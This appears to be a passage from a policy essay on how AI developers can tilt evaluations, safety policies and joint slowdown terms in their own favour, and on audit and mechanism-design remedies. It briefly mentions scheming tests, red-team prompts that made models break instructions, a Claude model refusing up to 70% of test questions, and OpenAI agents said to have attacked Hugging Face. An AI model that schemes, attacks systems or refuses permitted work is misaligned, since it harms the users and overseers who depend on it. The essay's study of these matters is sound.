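Private testing also gives a developer users' questions to learn from. When the researchers entered three variants instead of one, the share of the site's questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 hard questions from Arena, using another AI model as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The extra Arena data didn't improve scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test. A developer could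 therefore raise its rank on this leaderboard without making its model better at other things, and rerunning the test wouldn't reveal this.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, test nine variants. It said the simulated gain of 100 points came from an arbitrarily chosen variance, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It argued that even this gain would shrink towards zero as new users voted on the released model.

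Luck alone could plausibly explain the 11 points. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be expected to score about 14 points too high. New votes correct for luck. But variants also differ in ways that voters like, and new votes from the same kind of voter won't remove that part of the gain. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site is helping developers find their best models. That is fair if the ranking measures what readers care about, but less reassuring if they take the score as evidence of something broader, such as general ability or safety.

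Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that was customised to please voters and was different from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it promised to update its own policies.

The site has since renamed itself Arena and changed several rules. By September 2025, LMArena's published policy (2025) explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants. Later that month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release. This goes further than the plan in its reply, which covered only cases with more than ten variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, adds that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it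 has begun. A developer that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it has tested the model again.

The table compares the study's recommendations with the rules in force in late October 2026, as set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation, April 2025 | Arena's rules, October 2026 |
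|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted; only the developer sees private scores, and it can withdraw a variant during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No stated limit |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show users the models whose scores are least certain more often | Public models usually have equal chances |
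| List every retired model | Adopted |

The new rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and swapped models, but readers still cannot tell whether a model at the top of the ranking was its developer's only candidate or the best of 40. Arena could fix this without naming any unreleased model by printing beside each score how many private variants the developer had tested in the previous three months and how those variants scored.

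### Rerunning the reasonable alternatives

If a developer won't publish its full list of runs, an auditor with access to the model can run the alternatives itself. Social scientists do something similar, called a multiverse analysis, when they analyse one dataset in every defensible way. No evaluator appears to have published such a check on an AI safety commitment.

To check the developer with the threshold of 45, the auditor lists the reasonable ways to run the test. There might be four wordings of the prompt, three limits on attempts (one, ten or 100 per question), two graders (human experts or an AI model) and two cut-offs for how complete an answer must be to count as dangerous. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 set-ups. The auditor runs them all on the same version of the model, ranks the scores and sees where the developer's set-up falls.

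If the developer had chosen neutrally, as if at random, its set-up would have a one in 48 chance, or about 2%, of being the most favourable. One such result is a reason to ask questions, but several commitments together give stronger evidence. If a developer makes five independent choices, the chance that all five fall in the most favourable quarter of their lists under a neutral draw is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The chance that at least four fall in that quarter is 1.6%.

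The auditor should also report how much the choice of set-up mattered. If all 48 scores lie between 38 and 41, the developer passes under every set-up, and the rank of the one it used matters little. If only three set-ups pass and the developer used one of them, its pass depends on that choice. Scores also vary from run to run, so the auditor needs to repeat the runs with close scores before ranking the set-ups.

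These probabilities assume independent choices, which developers rarely make. The same team may always use a short prompt and few attempts because that is the company's standard method. If that habit determined all five choices, they amount to a single choice, and the chance that all five look favourable is 25%, not 0.1%. Even with only a 50% chance that one habit determined them all, the overall probability is about 12.5%. The auditor should therefore examine each part of the set-up separately. A developer that always allows one attempt to save money, and otherwise chooses neutrally, is choosing from 16 set-ups, so its chance of choosing the most favourable one rises from 2% to about 6%.

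A good reason for the choice further weakens the inference that the developer was favouring itself. The 2% is the chance that a neutral draw would pick the most favourable set-up, not the chance that the developer is innocent. Suppose one in five developers selects in its own favour, and these developers pick the most favourable set-up 80% of the time. If the others choose neutrally, and so pick it 2% of the time, there is a 91% chance that a developer using that set-up is one that selects in its own favour. But if it is also the cheapest and most common set-up, honest developers might use it 20% of the time, and the figure falls to 50%. Records from before the test would help. If a developer used the same set-up on its previous three models, including when it was unfavourable, that is good evidence that it didn't choose the set-up to favour itself.

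An auditor can also choose the list of set-ups to favour one side. Suppose the developer's set-up ranks 12th of 48, counting from the most favourable. Adding 52 harsher set-ups makes it 12th of 100, which looks more suspicious, while adding 52 more lenient ones makes it 64th. The auditor could defend every addition in either case, as the million plausible procedures for BADA55 showed. The auditor should therefore fix the list before running anything, let the developer and a critic each propose additions, and publish all the scores so that readers can drop the set-ups they find silly. The auditor should also report every commitment it examined, because checking 50 honest ones gives a 65% chance of finding at least one with the most favourable of 48 set-ups.

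A developer that expects this check can choose the 13th most favourable set-up, just outside the best quarter, but it then gains much less. With the standard deviation of 4 used earlier, the lowest of 48 scores would be about 8.9 points below the average, and the 13th lowest only about 2.6 points below. The threat of a rerun can therefore reduce selection even if reruns never detect it.

Running a test 48 times can be expensive, especially for AI agents that work for hours on each task. An auditor could instead draw ten set-ups at random from the list and compare the developer's set-up with those, though this would give a less precise rank. The auditor also needs the original model, so the agreement should require the developer to keep a copy of each version it tested.

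### Terms rewritten once a model is known

A rerun checks how a developer applied its terms, but not whether the developer rewrote them, or settled what they mean, after learning how its model performs. An outsider can ask whether a revision loosened the terms, whether a model the developer already had would have broken the old ones, and what reason the developer gave at the time. The timing of a revision is weak evidence on its own, because developers release models so often that almost every revision will come shortly before a release, and a policy written in 2023 may need changing for good reasons.

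Anthropic dropped its promise to define its fourth AI Safety Level before reaching the third, and the dates partly favour the company. A spokesperson told Obsolete that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The revision came seven months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so results from that model are less likely to have prompted it, although Anthropic could have foreseen that some model would soon reach the third level. Anthropic also applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them, which a company bending its rules to suit a model would have been less likely to do.

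Anthropic had promised to define tests for warning signs before it trained any third-level model, but those tests are missing. When it released Opus 4, it announced that it had ruled out the need for fourth-level protection. If it had defined the tests in advance, readers could have compared its conclusion with them. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chose its tests before or after it saw the model's results.

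Anthropic denied that it can change the policy at any time. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold it to account. This process makes a careless change less likely, but only the Trust, if anyone, represents the people relying on the promise. The Trust's own role was in some doubt, because it was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete found only four directors listed in total in May 2025.

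Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, the third version of its policy, went much further and dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to TIME by saying that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The pressure Karnofsky described to clear models was a related reason.

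This looks more like open renegotiation than adversarial selection, because Anthropic stated that it was giving something up and why. Anyone who had relied on the pause still lost something. The policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. It is harder to say whether a particular model made this one inconvenient. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing what it knew in February 2026 about its models' capabilities and its safeguards, including for models still in training. Its explanation would be fairly convincing if no model was close to triggering a pause, but if one was, competition would be only part of the reason for the change.

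OpenAI could release GPT-5.3-Codex without rewriting its policy because it read wording it called ambiguous as requiring safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate such autonomy. The safeguards would therefore depend on a finding that OpenAI cannot reliably make, and it would be strange if the policy's drafters had intended that. OpenAI also wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

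OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading from the start. A memo or draft that set out that reading before anyone had tested GPT-5.3-Codex would be good evidence of this. Without one, an auditor could do what many courts do with contracts and read an ambiguous term against the side that drafted it. Developers would then have a reason to clarify their wording before they know which meaning they will need.

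Loosened terms need a similar rule. A developer could promise that looser terms will apply only to models whose training starts after it publishes them, and that the old terms will still cover every model it already has. It would occasionally be stuck with an outdated requirement for some months, and an outside body could grant exceptions for plain mistakes. But it could no longer exempt an existing model from a test by changing the policy, so readers would have much less reason to question its motives.

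## Agreeing joint terms among rival developers

When rival developers agree on joint terms, each proposes terms and weighs those the others propose. Each knows its own plans better than the others do, so it can suggest a rule that sounds fair but burdens its rivals more than itself. Proposals in 2026 to jointly slow frontier development have made this a practical problem.

### The proposal to slow down together

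In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not ask anyone to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for the others.
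2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step requires rivals to agree on terms, and the law firm Holland & Knight describes some possible ones. A model that showed a certain ability, such as exploiting software flaws at a given success rate, would have to pass agreed alignment checks before its developer could release it or develop it further. Other terms could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

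The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei modelled his proposed speed limit on the US–Soviet SALT agreements, and conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable". The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. This is a serious problem for an agreement with China, but a smaller one among companies with embedded evaluators, who can look inside. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step for verifying any limit.

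*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes an earlier scheme that ties slowdowns to test results. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and the other developers pause related work too. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models. The developer furthest ahead will usually fail first, so a pause that covers everyone protects its lead, while a pause that covers only the failed model lets the others catch up.

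Amodei's follow-up essay in November put more weight on law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants rules for developers at or near the frontier. Among other things, they would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. A short first trial is reasonable, but a rival could fairly ask why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 60.

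### Whom a slowdown would favour

Smaller developers answered that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown "is not a neutral safety policy".

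Chinese commentators made a similar argument about countries. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the state newspaper Global Times that the leaders were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and tests more easily than later entrants. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, another state newspaper, as calling the plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

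Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's call for mandatory embedded evaluators as *raising rivals' costs*, in which a company voluntarily accepts a burden and then gains an advantage when the state imposes it on competitors. These critics have interests of their own, since Cohere competes with Anthropic and Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, but they could still be right about who would gain.

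Amodei had already answered part of the criticism in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller ones an advantage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* partly supports this claim. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. This would spare a small start-up the cost of compliance. A mid-sized company just over the limits would benefit less, since it would face much the same fixed costs as the leaders with far less revenue to pay them.

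The critics are also partly attacking a freeze that Amodei didn't propose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Such a limit holds back the leader first, and a company six months behind could keep working until it reached the same level.

Even so, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Because he openly favoured the United States over China, that part of his plan is bargaining rather than adversarial selection. Whether the plan is neutral among American companies depends on a rule that nobody has written yet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the proposal's author runs the company currently winning the race.

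### Five rules for three invented developers

The choice of rule matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Three developers have trained their largest models with 10, 6 and 3 units of computing power, and they plan to use 20, 15 and 12 for their next ones. The first developer now uses 3.3 times as much as the third. Without an agreement, that ratio would fall to 1.7.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Total | First's lead over third |
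|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 15 | 12 | 47 | 1.7 times |
| Freeze at today's level | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 | 3.3 times |
| Growth of at most 50% | 15 | 9 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 3.3 times |
| Increase of at most 5 units | 15 | 11 | 8 | 34 | 1.9 times |
| Equal cut of 40% from plans | 12 | 9 | 7.2 | 28.2 | 1.7 times |
| Common ceiling of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | None |

None of these rules is neutral, though each treats all developers alike in some sense. A freeze preserves the current lead that the first developer was about to lose. A common ceiling removes that lead and requires no change from the third developer, which planned to use 12 units anyway. An equal cut keeps the planned ratio between developers.

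Rules that are equally or almost equally strict on safety can leave developers in different competitive positions, so a proposer can pick the version that suits it and defend its choice entirely on safety grounds. If the danger grows with total computing power, a growth limit of 50% and a cut of 40% are almost equally strict, but the first developer's lead is 3.3 times under the growth limit and 1.7 times under the cut. If the danger depends on the largest model, the 40% cut and the common ceiling are equally strict, since both limit that model to 12 units, but the first developer keeps its planned lead only under the cut.

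The rules also reward different kinds of cheating. Under the equal cut, the third developer can claim it planned to use 20 units, so that a 40% cut still leaves it 12 to train with. If all three exaggerate their plans by two thirds, the agreement changes nothing. Something similar may have happened in the 1980s, when several OPEC members suddenly reported much larger oil reserves while reserves could affect their production quotas. Many analysts suspect they were bargaining for higher quotas, although some of the earlier figures may have been too low.

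A freeze is based on models that already exist, so developers would find it harder to cheat by submitting false plans, but a developer that expects a freeze can rush a large training run before the freeze starts. A ceiling gives developers a reason to redefine what counts towards it. They could split one run into two, or move work to a stage of training that the ceiling doesn't cover.

### Procedures that limit the drafter's advantage

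Since the developers will disagree about which rule is fair, they could instead agree on a procedure for choosing one.

**One side writes two packages and the other chooses.** This does not stop the drafter from favouring itself. A child who cuts a cake for two has a reason to cut evenly because the other child picks first, but a joint agreement binds both sides to the same package, so the drafter loses nothing by offering two that are bad for the other side. For example, the first developer could offer a freeze or a growth limit of 50%, and its lead over the third would be 3.3 times either way.

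The packages need to describe two roles, so that the chooser takes one and the drafter gets the other. One role might allow 15 units but require a 90-day wait before the developer can use the new model for research, while the other allows 12 units with no wait. If the drafter makes one role much better, the chooser will probably take it. But the drafter can still exploit what it knows about the chooser. Suppose the first developer is drafting, and the third developer, which is choosing, has hardware for only 12 units. The first developer can offer one role with 20 units and a one-day wait, and another with 12 units and no wait. Unless the third developer takes the larger role to deny it to its rival, it will take the smaller one, and the first developer will keep its whole plan.

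The developers fix the formula before disclosing their positions. A developer that doesn't know whether it will be first or third has a reason to choose a formula it could accept in either place. But in practice the developers know roughly who is ahead, so the procedure would work better for a rule that takes effect in three years, when the order may have changed. Even then, a developer that has secretly ordered a huge number of chips will have a better idea of its future position than the others do.

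Once the developers know the formula, they know which figures to exaggerate. Basing the formula on computing records from before the talks could prevent this, but it would reward the developers that raced hardest and so favour the leader.

Each developer sends a sealed figure to a trustee, who applies a formula and announces only the result, so rivals don't see each other's plans. Some formulas are harder to skew by exaggerating. Suppose three developers propose common ceilings of 20, 15 and 12. The average is 15.7, but the first developer can raise it to 42.3 by naming 100 instead. The median is 15, and it stays at 15 if the first developer names any higher figure.

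Hervé Moulin (1980) showed in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* that no party can gain by misstating its preference under the median rule, as long as each party has one favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it. Two developers can still rig the result by agreeing to name the same figure. The median is also not neutral, because here it gives the second developer the ceiling it wanted.

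**An arbitrator picks one of two final offers.** If an arbitrator tends to split the difference, each side has a reason to make an extreme offer. In *final-offer arbitration*, which American baseball uses for players' salaries, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

Brams and Merrill (1983) showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* that the two offers still won't meet in the middle. Suppose the first developer wants a high ceiling and the third a low one, and the arbitrator will pick the offer closer to the ceiling she considers fair. Both sides expect her figure to be about 15, with a standard deviation of 2. The best offers are then 12.5 and 17.5, which are 2.5 standard deviations apart, and each has an even chance of winning.

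A side that can predict the arbitrator has a large advantage, as the better-informed side does in selecting arbitrators. If the first developer knows her figure is exactly 15, it can offer 17.4 and be sure of beating 12.5. A side can also include a one-sided clause in an otherwise reasonable offer, because the arbitrator cannot remove it. Letting her decide each clause separately would prevent this, but she might then combine clauses that don't work together.

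### When a trustee can cheat unnoticed

A trustee who sees all the sealed figures might favour one of the developers. *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies this kind of problem. In its model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, and can break the rules unnoticed if what each bidder sees could also have happened had the auctioneer followed them.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can falsely claim that the second was 99, and the winner can't tell. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't inflate the price, but bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

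Akbarpour and Li proved that no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue has all three of the following properties:

- Bidders submit one sealed bid each.
- Bidders always do best by bidding their true value.
- The auctioneer can't profit by cheating unnoticed.

An open auction with rising prices has the second and third properties. The auctioneer can invent a rival bidder to push up the price, but the real bidder may then drop out. With the right starting price, that risk outweighs the expected gain.

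The proof covers auctions, but the test for undetected cheating also applies to a trustee for AI developers, who sells nothing. If three developers submit sealed figures of 20, 15 and 12, an honest trustee announces the median, 15. A trustee that favours the first developer could announce 18 instead. The first developer would believe that a rival had named 18, and the other two would each believe that one rival had named 18 and the other at least 18. None of them would have evidence of cheating unless they compared figures.

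A different formula would let developers detect some of this cheating. If the ceiling is the lowest figure anyone named, the trustee can't announce more than 12, because the third developer would know the figure was wrong. The trustee could still announce 10, since each developer would assume a rival had named it.

The developers can also publish hashes of their figures beforehand, and require whoever named the announced ceiling to open its hash. Nobody could then pass off 18 as the figure they submitted. But a trustee working with the first developer could still announce that developer's real figure, 20, and the developer could open its hash to confirm it. To rule this out, the developers need evidence that the ceiling is the middle figure. If they can wait until the agreement expires, they could get that evidence by opening all three hashes then.

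Cryptography can remove the need for a single trustee. In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Adding up the three plans is a simple case. Each developer splits its plan into three numbers that add up to it modulo 101, keeps one and sends one to each rival.

| | First receives or keeps | Second receives or keeps | Third receives or keeps |
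|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's plan, 20 | 33 | 71 | 17 |
| Second developer's plan, 15 | 60 | 8 | 48 |
| Third developer's plan, 12 | 5 | 90 | 18 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 98 | 68 | 83 |

Each developer announces only the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 249, which is 47 modulo 101, the correct total of the plans. Each number a developer receives from a rival is random on its own, so the developer learns nothing about the rival's plan from it.

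By the late 1980s, cryptographers had shown that groups can calculate any formula in this way, including a median, although comparisons take more work than sums. Danish farmers used the method in 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. About 1,200 of them submitted encrypted bids, according to Bogetoft and colleagues (2009) in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. The sugar company Danisco, the farmers' association and a research project calculated the market price together. Unencrypted bids could have revealed the farmers' finances to Danisco, the only buyer.

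Joint computation keeps the developers' inputs secret but doesn't ensure that they are true. A developer that would have sent a trustee an inflated plan can enter the same figure here, so someone still has to check the plan against orders for chips and power. With only three parties, the result can also reveal much of what the inputs were meant to hide. The first developer can subtract its own 20 units from the total of 47 and learn that its rivals plan 27 between them. If two developers share what they know, they can work out the third's plan exactly.

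### The antitrust dispute

A joint slowdown may also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies agreed to slow progress and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They point out that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

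ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to rivals deciding the matter among themselves.

The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. US courts require more than similar behaviour by competitors to establish a conspiracy. In his post on 12 September, Altman agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", but he promised only one specific step, accepting embedded evaluators. None of the reported statements set a date or a limit on computing power. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case against developers that agreed to one of the five rules in the example.

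Safety would be a weak defence for an agreement among rival developers to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that courts treat a bare agreement of this kind as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits. In a 1978 case the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban its members from competing on price because cheap engineering could be dangerous. The firm thinks a court would treat developers very differently if they funded safety research together but set their own timelines.

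European regulators have punished rivals for agreeing to limit technical progress. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. The Commission found that the three had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although the technology existed. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The case also shows that talks about a shared standard can leave the public less protected than competition would have.

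Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Whether developers need a waiver depends on the form of the slowdown. They don't need one for embedded evaluators, because each developer can appoint them alone, but they probably do for a joint ceiling.

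Regulation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. A new law may become more likely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook for regulation to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. A law would not end adversarial selection, because developers could still lobby for the rule that suits them, but they would have to lobby a legislature that also hears from their smaller rivals.

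### What a neutral intermediary can do in law

A trustee can reduce the legal risk that rivals learn each other's plans and use them to compete less. American regulators once gave hospitals and doctors a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages. An outside party had to run the survey, using data at least three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25% of the figure by weight. The regulators withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because they no longer thought such conditions gave reliable protection. Three AI developers sharing training plans would not have qualified anyway, because there are too few of them and the plans concern the future.

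Using a trustee doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of industrial chemicals, kept the documents of one cartel in its safe and calculated how far each member had deviated from its agreed market share. The European Commission fined it €1,000 for its role in that cartel and €348,000 in a later case. In 2015 the EU's highest court confirmed that a company can be liable for helping to run a cartel even if it does no business in the cartel's market. A trustee for a joint ceiling would provide very similar services to AC-Treuhand's.

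The safer arrangement is for the intermediary to work for a public authority. When the Commission approves a merger on conditions, it usually requires a *monitoring trustee*. If two companies promise to sell a factory, for example, the trustee checks that they keep it running properly until they have sold it. The appointment works as follows:

1. The companies propose one or more candidates who are independent of them.
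2. The Commission approves a candidate or rejects them all. If it also rejects the next proposals, it can name a trustee itself.
3. The companies pay the trustee, but the Commission can give it instructions and receives its reports.
4. The companies can't replace the trustee without the Commission's approval.
5. If they miss the deadline for the sale, a second trustee can sell the factory without a minimum price.

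The fifth step gives the companies a strong reason to keep their promise. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the Commission made its approval conditional on a trustee having access to Google's records, staff, facilities and technical information. A large technology company can therefore accept an outsider with such access when it needs a regulator's approval.

The EU model still lets companies propose candidates for trustee and pay the trustee's fee. Firms that want this work depend on being proposed in future mergers, so they have some reason to want a reputation for being easy to work with. The Commission's power to reject candidates and give instructions limits this pressure. For an AI slowdown, a public authority could appoint the trustee itself, receive each developer's plans through the trustee and set the limits by order, so that the developers would not have to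 agree with each other.

### The cross-evaluation of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have already completed a much smaller joint arrangement. In early summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI published a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

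| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tests | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public programming interface, with some safety filters relaxed | The same |
| The tester's own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |

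The arrangement did not let the company being tested choose the tests, and few of the 2026 agreements rule this out as clearly. It also used models already on sale, so neither company could prepare a special version without changing what its customers received.

The tester still had many choices that could favour its own models. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported. In Anthropic's largest set of tests, a version of Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with each model. These started from about 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary. Claude also scored the conversations. It did not see which model it was judging, except in rare cases where the model identified itself, but it might still have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own.

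The choice of reasoning settings could also have favoured either side. In those conversations, Anthropic ran its own models without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and compared them with o3 and o4-mini, which always reason. This may have put Claude at a disadvantage, because reasoning models generally did better in the exercise. But OpenAI found that Opus 4 did worse on its scheming tests with reasoning switched on.

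Some of OpenAI's tests were biased in Anthropic's favour. For one, human testers had looked for prompts that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to Claude. Claude resisted them better than o3 did, which OpenAI acknowledged was unsurprising. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

Each company also published results that made its rival look good. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude was the best at following its developer's instructions over a user's, but that it refused as many as 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts. These mixed results are good evidence against either company crudely picking tests to favour itself. They don't rule out subtler choices, because Anthropic ran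 only some of its internal tests and outsiders can't see the rest.

The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This let each correct errors, but also gave each a chance to soften its findings in return for similar treatment. In another round, they could reduce that risk by sealing their reports before the exchange and publishing any later changes. They could also pool their tests, draw some by lot and have an outsider run those on both companies' models with the same settings. The companies could do without these precautions in the 2025 exercise because all the models were already public and no release depended on the results. If a rival's test could delay a company's next model, both companies would have far more to gain from choosing the tests.
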